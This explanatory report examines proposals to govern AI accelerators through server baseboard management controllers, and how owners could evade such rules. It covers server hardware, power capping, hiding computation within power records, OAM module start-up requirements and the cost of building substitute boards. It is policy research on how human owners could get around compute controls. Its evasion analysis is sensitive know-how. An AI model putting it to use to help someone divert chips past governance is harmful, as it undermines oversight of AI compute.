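# Moving AI accelerators into unmanaged servers to avoid governance through baseboard management controllers

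## Accelerators, baseboards and management controllers

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's and AMD's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units). Each accelerator sits in a server that supplies it with power, cooling, data and instructions. Most of these servers also contain a much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which operators use to monitor and control the server remotely. Some researchers have proposed putting rules for the use of AI chips into the BMC, partly because a server part is easier to change than a chip. But because the rules would then be in separate hardware from the chip, an owner might be able to avoid them by moving the accelerator to a server whose BMC applies no rules or that has no BMC.

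Governance through the BMC is still a proposal, and as of early December 2026 no government appears to have adopted a rule that works this way. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on computing figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes the mechanisms that would enforce limits, rather than monitor use, as mostly policy proposals.

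The closest thing to a law is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling advanced chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate was considering in November for the annual defense authorization act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition of a "chip security mechanism" from the version that a House committee passed in March. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. This is broad enough to include a management controller. But the bill is about where a chip is, while BMC-based governance could also cover what the chip does.

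### One server from the outside in

Nvidia's DGX B300 is a good example because it is sold as a complete machine and documented part by part. The *DGX B300 User Guide* (Nvidia, 2025) lists the outer box, or chassis, as 44 cm high, 90 cm deep and 168 kg in weight. Twelve 3.2 kW power supplies convert the building's alternating current to direct current, and the machine consumes about 14.5 kW. Nearly all of that becomes heat, so the fans move about 1,500 cubic feet (42 cubic metres) of air through the chassis every minute. Nvidia also sells a version for racks that distribute direct current along a shared metal bar. This version has no power supplies and weighs 45 kg less.

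The server has two large trays that slide out on rails. The motherboard tray holds the host, which runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators. The host in this server has two Intel Xeon processors and two terabytes of memory. The GPU tray holds eight B300 accelerators, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, and the network cards that link them to other servers.

The BMC sits on its own small replaceable card, called a Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). On older designs, the manufacturer builds the BMC into the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a plug-in card lets an operator replace the controller and keep the rest of the board.

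The baseboard is a large circuit board inside the GPU tray that carries the accelerators and connects them to each other, to power and to the host. Nvidia's baseboard is called HGX. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes the H100-generation version, which measures 553 by 416 mm, weighs about 32 kg with its heat sinks, and draws up to 6.86 kW at a nominal 48 to 54 volts. It holds eight modules, each of which is an accelerator on its own small circuit board that plugs flat onto the baseboard.

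The baseboard also carries switch chips for NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between accelerators. A large AI model does not fit in one accelerator's memory and has to run on several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The fifth generation of NVLink moves 1.8 terabytes a second in and out of each accelerator, roughly fourteen times as much as a full-width PCIe 5.0 link (the standard connection for expansion cards). An accelerator without NVLink still computes, but it is much less useful for large models.

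### The data path and the sideband

Two separate sets of wires reach each accelerator. On the HGX board that Norton and Ober describe, every module has its own sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link to the host. This link is the data path, which the host uses to load programs, send data and collect results.

The sideband is the slow management wiring. On the same board it consists of two I2C buses (a common two-wire connection), a USB 2.0 link and a single-lane PCIe 2.0 link. The USB link ends at the host management controller (HMC), the baseboard's own management processor, which reports to the server's BMC. A sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries about 63 gigabytes a second in each direction, while an I2C bus at 400 kHz, its top speed here, carries at most 50 kilobytes a second, less than a millionth as much.

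Ordinary expansion cards have the same division. AMD's documentation for its Alveo accelerator cards distinguishes between in-band communication, which comes from the host over PCIe, and out-of-band communication, in which the server's BMC connects over I2C to a small controller on the card. PCIe needs a good deal of power and works only when the host is fully on, as Cisco explains in a paper on its servers, so management software uses slower, low-power buses such as I2C when the host is off.

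A controller on the sideband can take readings from an accelerator, but the accelerator's work travels over other wires. Petrie and Aarne count this as a drawback of using the DC-SCM, since an attacker may find its readings easier to fake. This separation also means that the host can, in principle, send work to an accelerator without involving the BMC. Whether a given accelerator will start with nothing connected to its sideband depends heavily on the board.

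The sideband does provide one strong means of control, which is limiting power. A B300 accelerator can receive power limits from its own firmware, software on the host, and the out-of-band channel, and the strictest limit applies. In an example in Nvidia's guide, capping the whole server at 6 kW lowers each accelerator's limit from 700 to 562 watts.

### What a BMC does on an ordinary day

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) describes BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from the operating system and allow remote management "even when the system is shut down". They can do so because a server that is shut down still has standby power. Nvidia warns in its server safety instructions that pressing the power button does not cut this power, which stays on as long as the machine is plugged in.

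Most of the BMC's work is routine. It reads temperatures and voltages, runs the fans, logs faults and keeps an inventory of the server's parts. On the DGX B300, the inventory entry for each GPU includes a unique identifier, the firmware version and the number of memory pages that the GPU has retired as faulty. An administrator can log in remotely through the BMC's own network port to see the server's screen, switch the machine on or off and install new firmware. The server maker Supermicro advertises much the same functions for its machines, including power capping and GPU monitoring.

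The BMC is most useful when something breaks. If fewer than three of the DGX B300's twelve power supplies are working, the server will not boot and only the BMC remains available. On the older DGX B200, which has six supplies, Nvidia says that pulling two power cables triggers a BMC alert and lowers each accelerator's power limit from 1,000 to 800 watts.

All this requires broad authority over the machine. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that BMC firmware is "highly privileged" and that intruders can use it to control a server while bypassing the usual security tools. A regulator might find the same privileges useful. Normally, though, the server's owner controls the BMC, setting its password and deciding which network it can reach. The DGX B300 limits the owner's control by accepting only firmware with a valid signature.

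### Cards, modules and shared boards

Accelerators that an owner can handle individually come in three forms. A PCIe card fits the standard expansion slot of an ordinary server or workstation. SXM is Nvidia's proprietary module format and fits Nvidia's own baseboards. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body for shared hardware designs, publishes an open alternative, the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM), which any manufacturer can use.

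The flat modules exist because cards served large AI jobs badly. Meta's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* reports that fast links between cards needed extra connectors and cables, which weakened the signal, obstructed cooling air and made repairs harder. The OAM format, which Meta helped to develop, measures 102 by 165 mm and allows up to 700 watts on a 48-volt supply. It provides up to eight sixteen-lane links, of which one or two go to the host and the rest to other modules. Supermicro's *PCIe Interface* lists Intel's Gaudi 3 as an OAM 2.0 part with a sixteen-lane PCIe link.

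OAM modules sit on a Universal Baseboard (UBB), the open counterpart of HGX. The two designs have been converging. According to the Open Compute Project's *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec to OCP OAI*, when Nvidia gave the OCP the physical specification of its H100 baseboard, the group undertook to bring UBB 2.0 as close to it as possible so that server makers could reuse one system design for different accelerators. The similarity does not extend to how modules attach to the board, so an SXM module does not fit an OAM position.

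Rack-scale systems have no separate host. Nvidia's DGX GB200 fills a whole rack with 18 thin compute trays, each holding two Grace processors and four Blackwell accelerators on shared boards. According to the *DGX GB200 User Guide* (Nvidia, 2025), connectors at the back of the trays plug into cartridges of copper cable, which lead to nine trays of NVLink switches and make the 72 accelerators work as one. The trays take power from a common bus bar and cooling liquid from common pipes. The full rack draws about 120 kW. A BMC and an HMC together manage each compute tray.

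### Who makes each part

Whoever controls a part of a server can build rules into it, and no single company controls every part. Nvidia designs the accelerators, the SXM modules, the HGX baseboard and the firmware on them. It sells complete servers under the DGX name, but it also sells the baseboard to other firms, which build their own servers around it. Norton and Ober leave the chassis, the fans and the airflow to those firms.

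Servers with the same accelerators can differ considerably. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions* lists a liquid-cooled server that fits the same eight B300 accelerators as the DGX B300 into less than half the height. It has four large power supplies instead of twelve and a choice of Intel or AMD host processors. Server makers also sell rack-scale systems. Lenovo Press describes a Lenovo version of Nvidia's 72-accelerator GB300 rack.

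The BMC has its own supply chain. Supermicro's recent servers use the AST2600, a chip from the specialist firm ASPEED, and run Supermicro's firmware on it. Large buyers can substitute parts. Petrie and Aarne mention that Amazon fits network cards from a different manufacturer in its 72-accelerator racks. An owner can also choose the controller by ordering a whitebox server, an unbranded machine that a contract manufacturer makes to specification or that someone assembles from parts.

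Who writes a rule therefore matters as much as what it requires. A rule in Supermicro's BMC firmware would stay behind with the Supermicro chassis, whereas one that Nvidia put in the HMC or in the accelerator's own firmware would move with the hardware.

### Four units of removal

An owner removing an accelerator from a governed server can take varying amounts of the surrounding hardware with it. The table lists the options from the smallest unit to the largest.

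| Unit | What the owner takes | What the new location must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Card | One accelerator on a PCIe card | A standard slot, power and airflow |
| Module | One SXM or OAM accelerator | A baseboard or a substitute for one, power, cooling and a host |
| Baseboard | Usually eight modules with the links between them and, on recent Nvidia boards, the HMC | A chassis, power, cooling and a host |
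| Tray or rack | In Nvidia's GB200 system, four accelerators and two host processors per tray, or 72 accelerators per rack | For a tray, bus-bar power, liquid cooling and NVLink switches; for a rack, about 120 kW and liquid cooling |

None of these operations is unusual in itself. Technicians replace failed cards and modules, and Lenovo's service manual page *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* treats the whole eight-accelerator board as a replaceable part. But a repair puts the new part into the kind of server its maker designed it for, while an owner avoiding a rule has to make the part work in a different kind of server.

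The work involved in moving accelerators depends on the size of the unit moved. An owner who moves a single module must find or imitate nearly everything it depended on. Moving a baseboard keeps the fast links, but also keeps a management processor that Nvidia controls. A complete GB200 tray includes the BMC as well, so the tray stays under the same controller even in a new location and on a new network. To escape a rule in the BMC, the owner would still have to replace it or change its firmware.

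## How a management controller could enforce rules on AI chips

Petrie and Aarne make the fullest case for putting rules into the management controller, as one way to build what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). These would let AI developers prove how they use their chips without disclosing trade secrets. A "guarantee processor" would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues originally proposed placing a new processor between each accelerator and everything outside it (*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2024).

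Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from the day the manufacturer starts work. Because that is slow, they looked for existing components that could serve as guarantee processors after a replacement or a firmware update. Their candidates include the small processors already on AI chips, the network card, and the DC-SCM, the plug-in card that carries the BMC.

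### The case for the control module

The DC-SCM is easy to replace, and changing it should cause little disruption because the accelerators' speed hardly depends on it. It already receives information about the board, such as power use. Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks use a slightly smaller version with the same electrical interfaces, so much of one design could carry over to different servers.

The card also connects over PCIe, and Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to let it read the accelerator's memory. This would be the most valuable advantage, because the memory holds the model's weights and intermediate results, which reveal far more about a job than power use does. It is also the least certain, as they warn that a skilled owner might falsify the data as it passes through the server. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which isolates work on the GPU from the rest of the machine,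 currently blocks this kind of access too.

Their main objection is that a management controller's readings are easier to fake, because the controller is off the main data path. Ideally, a guarantee processor could also recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. A controller that reads sensors and runs fans has far less computing power than that requires, so a DC-SCM would have to be far more powerful than today's cards to meet this standard.

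For these reasons Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, which handles traffic between servers. They add that changing it would take more cooperation from chip designers and data center operators than changing a peripheral part such as the BMC, so the BMC is the easier but less secure choice. They also concede that an attacker may be able to separate any retrofitted part from the accelerator more easily than an integrated one.

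### What a controller could do

A controller could apply much simpler rules without checking any AI work. The table shows five actions and what effect each still has after someone removes the accelerator from the server.

| Action | What goes in | What happens | After the accelerator has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record power and temperature | Sensor readings | The controller stores them or sends them to an inspector | Past readings remain, but no new ones arrive |
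| Cap power | A limit in watts | The accelerator slows down to stay under the limit | The new server's owner sets the limit |
| Refuse to power on | A start request and a condition, such as a valid permit | Main power stays off | No effect if the new server supplies power and start-up signals |
| Shut down | A remote command or a breach of a rule | The server loses main power | No effect on the accelerator |
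| Report a missing accelerator | A list of expected parts and a list of parts present | The controller sends an alert | The removal itself triggers the alert |

The BMC already performs most of the necessary functions routinely. On the DGX B300, software can use them through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers from different makers, as Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support* explains. According to Nvidia's *Redfish API*, the company's DPS software already uses Redfish to set power limits and collect readings on DGX systems from the H100 to the GB300 generation. A regulator could also use Redfish to reach large numbers of controllers, but only if their owners granted access.

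A management controller can slow a forbidden job by capping each accelerator's power, but it cannot stop the job this way. The example in Nvidia's *Managing Power Capping* allows a limit between 200 and 1,000 watts for each accelerator, and the accelerator keeps running even at the lowest setting.

How much a power cap slows a GPU depends on the job. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, on 256 GPUs that typically run at up to 400 watts. Throughput fell only modestly as operators lowered the caps toward 400 watts, and more sharply below that. With caps in the middle of the tested range, pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model) slowed more than fine-tuning or running finished models. The operators set these caps from the host, but a limit from the BMC goes to the same unit inside the GPU.

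The BMC sets a limit that the accelerator enforces. If the accelerator is moved to another server, someone else sets the limit. An administrator can also change the limit without moving the accelerator. Lenovo's *PATCH* documents a similar BMC control with a setting that disables the limit.

**Recording power.** A power record seems harder to cheat, since every calculation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much an inspector could learn from one, assuming a perfect meter that the owner cannot touch. They model power as

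P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation costs and P₀ is everything else the machine consumes. The inspector sees only P. The owner can reduce r, for example by using a more compact number format or a lower voltage, and so fit more operations into the same energy.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the record cannot rule out. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the number format the owner has declared. If energy were the only constraint, it would be

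β = h(r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + ΔE₀/(r_hidden × C_max)

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use. r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything else, and C_max is the machine's full capacity. The owner can therefore hide more energy use when the machine does more declared work.

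Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, although it can run in a faster format. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If declared 16-bit work takes up half the period, the chip can perform as many hidden 8-bit operations in the other half as it could perform 16-bit operations in the whole period.

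Measurements from A100s gave an upper bound on β of 1.16, more than the machine's entire declared capacity. There may be no real schedule that reaches that figure, but one designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41. Extra conditions lowered the bound, to 0.059 in the most restricted case, where the inspector can rerun the declared work at an observed clock speed and voltage.

A BMC would do worse than the perfect meter in this analysis, because its sensors and firmware are inside a machine that the owner controls. Kimpson and colleagues say this kind of monitoring depends on tamper-resistant sensor connections and firmware that can prove its own integrity, and that neither exists yet. The accelerator's own readings do not solve the problem, because current GPUs provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, *Timing and Memory Telemetry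 on GPUs for AI Governance*, 2026).

**Controlling power.** Withholding or cutting power is the strongest of the five actions. Because the BMC works independently of the operating system, an owner cannot block a shutdown by changing the host's software. But the power commands Nvidia lists for the DGX B300 apply to the system or chassis, so using them to stop one forbidden job would stop all eight accelerators.

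Enforcing rules through BMCs would also let intruders do more damage. If a regulator could shut down thousands of servers this way, anyone who broke into the shutdown system could do the same.

**Reporting a missing accelerator** is the action that best fits the problem of removal. The BMC's inventory identifies each GPU individually, so software can compare the parts present with an earlier list. The loss of a whole baseboard should be even easier to notice. According to DMTF, the standards body behind Redfish, open GPU baseboards like Nvidia's have their own management controller. Removing the baseboard would disconnect that controller and all the accelerators it manages.

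An alert still does not show where the accelerators have gone. It also has to travel over the owner's network, so a regulator would depend on the owner to keep the connection open.

Accelerators would often be missing for innocent reasons too. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Technicians don't remove an accelerator for every such fault, but a large data center will always have some out for repair. An inspector would need to see the removed parts, or reliable records of their disposal, to tell a repair from a diversion.

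### Control by position and control by cryptography

All these actions depend on how the controller is connected within the server. The BMC can cut power because it is wired to the power controls, and it can report a temperature because it is connected to the sensor. Another controller with the same connections could do the same things. The BMC loses this control over an accelerator when the accelerator is connected to something else.

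With cryptographic control, the accelerator itself would run only after receiving a permit with a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key could produce. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this "offline licensing". The chip would still need a permit if its owner moved it to another server.

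By default, a management controller has only the control that comes from its position in the server. Current accelerators have some of the components needed to make the chip require a permit, such as secure boot, but secure boot checks only that firmware comes from the manufacturer, not whether the owner may use the chip. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might add a permit requirement to existing accelerators. This would probably require substantial help from the chip designer, because the chips accept only signed firmware. An attacker with physical access might also defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

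A rule enforced with cryptography can still depend on which server the accelerator is in. Suppose a BMC refuses to turn on a server without a signed permit. The owner cannot forge the permit, and if the BMC accepts only signed firmware, the owner cannot easily delete the rule either. But the accelerator itself does not check for a permit, so the owner can move it to a server whose controller does not require one, without breaking any cryptography. Better protection for the BMC's firmware may even make moving the accelerator more attractive, because it removes the easier option of changing the software.

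If the accelerator itself required licences, a BMC could deliver them, but it would not be essential. Petrie and Aarne point out that licences can arrive by any channel, even on machines with no internet connection. The length of each licence would also matter. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the secure processor could block a chip that had gone, for example, three months without an update. If licences lasted that long, an accelerator removed just after a renewal could run for almost three months before it stopped.

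A rule in a baseboard's own management controller is an intermediate case. The rule still depends on where the modules are installed, but the controller moves with the board, so the owner would have to remove the modules from the board or defeat the controller to escape it.

### Three kinds of adversary

A management controller's power over AI chips depends on its position in the server. How much this weakness matters depends on who owns the hardware. An owner who fears detection will usually comply if the likely penalty, weighted by the chance of being caught, is greater than the gain from cheating. Petrie and Aarne therefore do not ask for perfect security, only for enough to make circumvention not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances.

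**A company under domestic oversight** has a lot to lose if a regulator catches it. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to tell only a few trusted employees about any tampering, because anyone who knew might become a whistleblower. If inspectors made random visits, the company could tamper with only a small number of devices, which it might then report as lost. Larger conspiracies do happen, as when dozens of employees took part in the technical changes that let Volkswagen cars cheat emissions tests. But moving thousands of accelerators would require technicians, new servers and floor space, all of which could leave evidence. A BMC rule is most likely to work against this kind of company, as long as someone regularly checks that the accelerators are still in their servers.

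A buyer evading export controls may have little to fear once the hardware is in a country where the exporting government cannot inspect it. Ansari describes a middle tier of well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions, who could use commercial equipment to physically attack selected chips. They would not need that equipment to evade a BMC rule, because they could openly move the accelerators to other servers. An alert from the original server might help investigators determine when the chips were diverted, but it could not stop them from running. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making chips report their location reliably, so that authorities could deactivate those in export-controlled countries. This again requires a mechanism that stays with the chip.

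**A state under an AI treaty** has the most skill, and how much it fears detection depends on whether it wants to appear compliant. If it does, it has to cheat secretly, perhaps with hundreds of specialists. Petrie and Aarne warn that it might also help design or manufacture the monitoring hardware and introduce hard-to-find weaknesses. If it openly abandons the treaty, detection no longer deters it, and it could assign thousands of experts to disabling the controls. Evidence of tampering may be enough to verify compliance, but enforcing the rules on a state that openly defies them would require hardware that stops working before anyone can remove its controls.

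Ansari worries less about physical attacks on chips than about sabotage in the supply chain, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. Evading a rule enforced through the BMC is easier. Moving an accelerator to another server leaves the chip intact and requires only ordinary technicians, whom a state could employ in large numbers.

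### The idea among the proposals of 2026

None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's 2026 feasibility taxonomy is a management controller. The nearest is power monitoring, which Ansari considers deployable now for coarse detection, though no published study has measured how often it would misclassify other computing as AI training. Off-switches built into chips and remote disablement both still require research and development. Ansari calls the political prospects of remote disablement speculative because many states would refuse to let another country have that power.

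A BMC could switch off a server today, so it would score well on technical readiness, but it is weak against an uncooperative owner. Ansari reaches a similar judgement about the performance counters already on AI chips, which are the cheapest way to measure computation but the easiest for an adversary to defeat. The paper recommends the counters for near-term domestic regulation of cooperative providers and prefers enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. A BMC would also suit the domestic role better than the international one.

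In other work from 2026, researchers try to avoid relying on equipment inside the owner's server. Kimpson and colleagues analyse meters that would sit on the power feed, physically separate from the chips, and that inspectors could add to existing data centers. Monfared and colleagues instead measure how the GPU responds to test computations, looking for changes in timing and memory behaviour that reveal other workloads. Their method is meant for cases where neither the host nor the accelerator is trustworthy. Both approaches could supply evidence that a BMC cannot, but inspectors still have to know where the accelerators are.

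*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes location central to its taxonomy of enforcement. It distinguishes preventing monitored chips from escaping control, preventing new chips from reaching uncontrolled owners, and finding hidden computing capacity. Like a BMC rule, the paper's preferred regime depends on where a chip is, but it covers a whole building rather than a single server. All chips go into monitored facilities with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and if other checks fail, the operator can cut power to every chip from one point. An accelerator removed from its server would still be in the guarded building, a second barrier that a BMC rule without inspections lacks.

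Once accelerators move from a governed server to an undeclared site, the task is to find hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first task to become impractical as facilities shrink. They report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is the power used by 690 servers like the DGX B300, so satellites could miss a much smaller installation.

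## What a module needs from its board before it will run

A controller can keep an accelerator from powering on, but this matters less if another server can easily supply the same power and start-up signals. Public specifications suggest that power sequencing, the order in which supply voltages, clocks and reset signals must reach a module, is one of the easier things for a designer to get right on a new board. Delivering enough clean power is harder, and for Nvidia's SXM modules the designer would also have to work without documents that Nvidia shares only with its partners.

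### The start-up order of an OAM module

The open OAM format has a public description of the whole process, in Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification*, release 2.0 of which dates from March 2023. An OAM module plugs into its baseboard through two connectors with 688 pins each, which carry all its power and signals. It starts in five steps:

1. The baseboard turns on the supplies. The main one is at about 48 volts, and there is a small one at 3.3 volts and an optional one at 12 volts. All of them must be within their limits before the next step, because a regulator that starts on too low a voltage may draw too much current or shut itself off.
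2. The baseboard signals that power is good. This signal also acts as the on switch for the module's own regulators, which convert the 48 volts to the much lower voltages that the chip uses.
3. The module's regulators start, and the baseboard's reference clocks begin to run. The clocks give the module and the host a common rhythm for their link. Meanwhile the baseboard should leave its other signals to the module undriven, since a voltage on the input of an unpowered chip can push current into circuits that are not ready for it.
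4. When its internal voltages are right, the module answers with a power-good signal of its own. This lets the board tell a working module from one whose regulators have failed.
5. At least 100 milliseconds later, the baseboard releases the PCIe reset. Until then, the reset holds the chip's logic in a known state while voltages and clocks settle. The module can then set up its link to the host.

These conditions are all electrical. The power-good and reset signals are voltages on pins and carry no identity, password or signature. The specification does not require the baseboard to prove which board it is or who owns it. If the host is in a separate box, the baseboard's own power-good signal replaces the host's. In Nvidia's HGX specification, Norton and Ober write that the power cables "may come from any power source".

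The five steps do not include any message from a BMC. Every OAM module must offer a sideband connection through which a controller can read its sensors and errors, but the start-up order does not require a controller to use it. The baseboard can use dedicated pins to make a module reduce its power, in three stages. A BMC could enforce a limit this way, but the default is normal power, so a board without this control would not slow the module down.

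The specification advises designers to check each module's requirements, and a manufacturer could add further conditions. Still, a cheap control chip can easily time a delay of 100 milliseconds, and some accelerators include the hardware to do it. Intel's D5005, an expansion card built around a programmable chip, has a small management controller that runs the power-on and power-off sequences and stays with the card if an owner moves it.

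### Enough power, delivered cleanly

An OAM 2.0 module can draw up to 1,000 watts, which is about 21 amps at 48 volts. Eight of them at full power draw about 167 amps. Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification* sets the limit for version 1.5 modules at 700 watts. The two connectors on the newer modules are 107 mm apart instead of 102 mm, so the modules do not fit boards made for the older ones, even though both follow an open standard.

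The board must supply more than the module's average power, because a processor's power use jumps when it begins a heavy calculation. The OAM 2.0 specification gives example limits for these jumps as multiples of the module's rated power. The table applies them to a 1,000-watt module. The last column shows the energy the module uses beyond what it would use at its rated power.

| Power | Longest duration | Current at 48 volts | Extra energy |
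|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 W | 20 microseconds | 42 A | 0.02 J |
| 1,750 W | 2 milliseconds | 36 A | 1.5 J |
| 1,500 W | 5 milliseconds | 31 A | 2.5 J |
| 1,250 W | 10 milliseconds | 26 A | 2.5 J |
| 1,100 W | 20 milliseconds | 23 A | 2 J |

The shortest spike needs very little energy, but it usually comes too suddenly for a power supply at the far end of a cable to respond in time, so capacitors close to the module have to provide the current. The longer spikes take around a hundred times as much energy, so they need larger capacitors and a power supply that reacts within milliseconds. Modules that share a job also tend to work and pause together. If eight of them doubled their power at once, they would draw 16 kW, or 333 amps.

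The cable between the supply and the board makes matters worse. Every cable has some resistance, and it also has inductance, which opposes changes in current. While the current is rising, the voltage lost along the way is

ΔV = RI + L × ΔI/Δt

where R is the cable's resistance, I the current, L the inductance, and ΔI the change in current over the time Δt. Take an inductance of one microhenry and a module that goes from 21 to 42 amps in 10 microseconds. With no capacitors to soften the jump, the inductance alone would cost 2.1 volts. A 1,000-watt module needs at least 44 volts, so on a 48-volt supply this would use up more than half of the margin. For the same reason, Norton and Ober advise that cables to the HGX baseboard be as short as possible, and no longer than a metre. They allow the input voltage to swing by at most 5.5 volts from peak to peak, counting both the supply's own ripple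 and its response to sudden loads.

If the voltage falls too far, the module's under-voltage protection can shut it off. This can happen even on a board that follows the start-up order correctly, because a module does not need full power to start. The fault may appear only when a large job drives all the modules to their maximum at once, and it may look like a defective chip. The Open Compute Project tells system builders to work closely with module suppliers to avoid such shutdowns, but an owner who is evading a rule can hardly ask a supplier for help.

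Overheating has a similar effect. A module that gets dangerously hot should turn off all its own supplies, and the baseboard should then cut its clocks and input power. The module stays off until the board switches its power off and on again.

A board for several modules must also carry very fast signals between them. In an example from the OAM 2.0 specification, a signal can lose 30 decibels between one module and another, which leaves a thousandth of its original power. Each module may account for 8 decibels, which leaves 14 for the board. If the board loses more than that, the links may run with errors or not at all. Fixed connections on the board also identify each module's position and the layout of the links, and some modules need this information to set up their links correctly. A module could start normally despite these link problems and still be of little use for a large AI model.

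All this takes skilled electrical engineering, but server manufacturers do this work for every new product. It raises the cost of a new board and the risk that the first version fails. These requirements don't give the original server any special control over the module.

### Timing, secrecy and authentication

Power supplies must settle before the regulators start, and reset must last until the clocks are stable. These timing rules protect the hardware, so a manufacturer would need them even if it wanted its modules to run in every server. Any board that meets these conditions will work.

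The conditions are harder to learn for SXM modules because Nvidia does not appear to have published a counterpart of the OAM specification. Norton and Ober's document covers the outer edge of the HGX baseboard, where the chassis connects, but it does not describe the connectors between the board and the individual modules or give a power-up sequence. It refers readers to Nvidia's HGX Platform Design Guide and to notes on NVOnline, the company's document portal for partners. Nvidia's *Collateral References* gives only NVOnline numbers for the specification of out-of-band management on the eight-accelerator Hopper board and for the guide to bringing up a GB200 system.

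A designer without these documents would have to work out the missing details from existing hardware, and would probably go through several failed prototypes. But the designer has to do this only once for each type of module. If D is the cost of the design, N the number of modules that will use it and c the cost of making each module's share of a board, the cost per module is

D/N + c

Secrecy raises D but has little effect on c. If, for illustration, it added $5 million to the design cost, an owner with eight modules would pay an extra $625,000 per module, while an owner with 50,000 would pay an extra $100. Secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle for someone with a single server but a minor one for a state or a large smuggling business. A small owner could also benefit from a large owner's design work by buying finished boards.

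Nvidia's marketing implies that developing a server without its MGX reference designs takes about 18 months. AIwire's *NVIDIA MGX Gives System Makers Modular Architecture to Meet Diverse Accelerated Computing* (2023) reports that MGX, a set of modular designs for servers, can cut a manufacturer's development costs by up to three-quarters and shorten development by two-thirds, to six months. These figures are promotional, and they apply to whole servers from companies that have Nvidia's cooperation. A team without that cooperation might need longer, though a board that only has to run one type of module is a smaller project than a commercial server.

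Nvidia can't keep the information very secret either, because every company that builds servers around its parts needs some of it. Six manufacturers signed up for MGX at its launch. A leaked design guide would save someone designing a new baseboard much of the work. Using an original baseboard avoids that work, because it already gives the modules everything they need.

The OAM specification requires every module to support secure boot, which authenticates the module's own firmware. Authentication could also make a module refuse an unfamiliar board, but the specification doesn't use it for that. Each time the module starts, a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip uses a public key to verify the signature on the rest of the firmware before letting it run. A version number in permanent memory stops anyone from loading an older release with known weaknesses, and the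 module keeps a second copy of its firmware in case the first is corrupted.

Moving a module to another board changes none of this, because the firmware still has the manufacturer's signature and passes the same check. The specification even provides for a change of owner, in which case the module should be able to cancel the previous owner's key or replace the ownership certificate.

Attestation also does not tie a module to a board, because the module proves its own identity and firmware rather than checking the board's. The OAM specification recommends attestation but does not require it. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a draft standard by Blocker, Bodner and other engineers from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, describes how it would work. The management controller asks the accelerator for its certificates, verifies its identity, and then requests signed measurements of its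 firmware. The controller can repeat this exchange at any time. The draft does not require the accelerator to be able to check the controller in return.

A governed server could therefore use attestation to detect a counterfeit or altered accelerator, and its BMC might withhold power from one that failed. An unmanaged server may never request attestation. A manufacturer could design a module that also checked its board, since the cryptography is well established, but neither document requires this.

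### Servers whose BMC helps to start the accelerators

In some of Nvidia's designs, the BMC itself helps power up the board. Axiado, which sells management and security chips for servers, quotes Nvidia's MGX specification as stating that "the BMC is responsible for enabling standby power" to the board that holds the processors. According to the quotation, the BMC then brings a programmable logic chip, or FPGA, out of reset. After that, the BMC can turn on the main power, on a user's command or because of a stored setting, and the host processor begins to boot.

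The MGX server specification does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check the context of the passage or which MGX designs it covers. Nvidia's other published MGX material mostly concerns racks and trays. Its slides from Hot Chips (2025), a chip design conference, list the chassis, the shapes of the compute boards, the bus bar, and the connections for cables and cooling liquid. When Nvidia announced in October 2024 which parts of the GB200 rack design it would share with the Open Compute Project, it named mechanical structures, cooling requirements and the space for cables, but did not mention power-up control.

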